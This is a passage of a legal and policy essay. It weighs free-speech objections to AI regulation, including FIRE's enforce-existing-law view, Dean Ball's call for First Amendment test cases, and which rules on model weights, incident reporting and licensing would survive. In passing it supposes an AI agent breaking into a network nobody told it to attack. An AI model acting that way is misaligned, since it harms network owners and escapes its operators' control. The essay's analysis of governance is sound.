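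CDT's known comments on open weights are older still. CDT (2024) urged the Commerce Department to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models and the internet. It warned against broad restrictions based on speculation. Marginal risk is still worth considering, but CDT was writing about models such as Llama 2, and the answer may be different for a model that can carry out a break-in by itself.

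### Existing law and very large harms

The main alternative these groups offer is to enforce existing laws. FIRE says that fraud is fraud "whether you use a pen or a keyboard", and that the law should punish the person who commits it rather than the instrument. If existing laws leave a gap, FIRE would accept a new law that is narrow, precise and "focused on actionable conduct".

Punishing offenders afterwards works well for the harms on FIRE's list, which are fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference. These happen often and usually have a victim who can complain and a wrongdoer to pursue. If the first penalty is too low to deter others, a legislature can raise it. An engineered epidemic, however, might happen only once, so raising the penalty after it would be little use.

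Damages also give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that would cause $10 trillion in harm. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected $10 billion in harm. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. The threat of a lawsuit would not justify the expense, even if victims were certain to win.

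Criminal law can act before an attack happens. Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is already a federal crime, and the police can arrest people for planning an attack. But they have to learn of the plan first, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die. FIRE's principle is also hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack, because the agent may be an instrument that no criminal is using.

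Existing laws can also be broad. FIRE's slides recommend consumer-protection law, which Florida's attorney general is using to try to halt OpenAI's new models. Police would use hacking law against people who attack computers with AI, but the ACLU, the Knight Institute and EFF want courts to read it narrowly so that companies cannot use it against reporters and researchers.

FIRE's second step, a narrow law on conduct, is more useful against very large harms. A duty to protect model weights from theft seems to fit that description. But FIRE also tells legislators in its slides to "avoid AI-specific regulatory regimes", and a law about model weights is specific to AI. FIRE does not appear to have explained which advice should take priority.

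### Dean Ball's call for test cases

In June 2026, soon after the Commerce Department's letter, Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI policy and, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), was head of strategic futures at OpenAI by July. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his post at length in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball thought the slogan "code is speech" would not be enough, and asked what facts would make the best case and who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue. He stressed that the technology is a large *language* model, which he thought should count for a lot.

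The lawyer Preston Byrne, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes the related argument that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, because the model only continues a text that the user's prompts started. He would let Congress regulate self-driving cars and industrial robots, but not language models used by ordinary people. AI agents do not fit that division, because they are language models that also operate computers, and much of the text they work from comes from websites and files that the user has never read.

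Ball expected people in AI safety to object that his view would make even mild regulation impossible. He replied that the government should regulate the frontier companies as entities rather than regulate their models. He would start from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and the companies' own safety frameworks, with private auditors checking compliance under government supervision. He acknowledged that the First Amendment would limit detailed rules about alignment (what goals and values a model has), and he was willing to accept that limit.

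Regulating companies avoids the First Amendment problem less completely than Ball suggests. Newspapers are companies too, and the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ink tax because it singled them out. If making a frontier model is protected expression, a law that applies only to companies making such models looks much more like that tax. The state laws Ball wants to build on also require companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk, and that requirement is the part most open to challenge.

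Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject Ball's premise. They argue that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive them. They add that protecting outputs as speech would harm society by hindering the government.

Mowshowitz raises a more practical objection. He predicts that if courts forbade any control over how people use a model, the government would stop companies from training powerful models, or would keep the models away from anyone it could not control. He also expects officials to work around or ignore rulings they find unacceptable. This prediction is plausible and gives a reason to fear Ball's victory, but it does not show that Ball is wrong about the Constitution. Since Ball wants to protect the creation of models as well, officials might turn to purchasing contracts and private requests, which are harder to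 challenge in court than a statute.

Ball's employer would benefit if he won, but that does not refute him. Developers of open-weight models would also benefit, though he has called such models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier development.

### What would survive if Ball won

Protected expression is still subject to some regulation. Film studios must obey fire codes, and a reporter who breaks into a computer can go to prison. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, concludes that legislators can make effective rules if they draft them carefully.

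Whistleblower protections would survive a free-speech challenge, and the government could still choose what to buy. Laws against hacking would still apply to what AI agents do, and victims could still sue an operator who carelessly deployed an agent. Incident-reporting requirements would probably survive too, since publishers already have to report serious workplace accidents.

A requirement to protect model weights from theft should also survive a legal challenge, at least if it does not copy SB 53's limit to models "designed for generality of output".

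A requirement to publish risk assessments would be harder to defend in court. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content before selling them to schools. If models had the same legal status as books, a developer could argue that making it publish how dangerous its model is resembles the Texas law. California would answer that a model's ability to help build a weapon is easier to measure than a book's indecency.

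Training licences would be affected most. A permit to start a large training run would resemble a licence to write more than a permit for a chemical plant. The government's best argument would then rest on Thomas v. Chicago Park District, which might cover a permit that depended only on computing power, security and containment.
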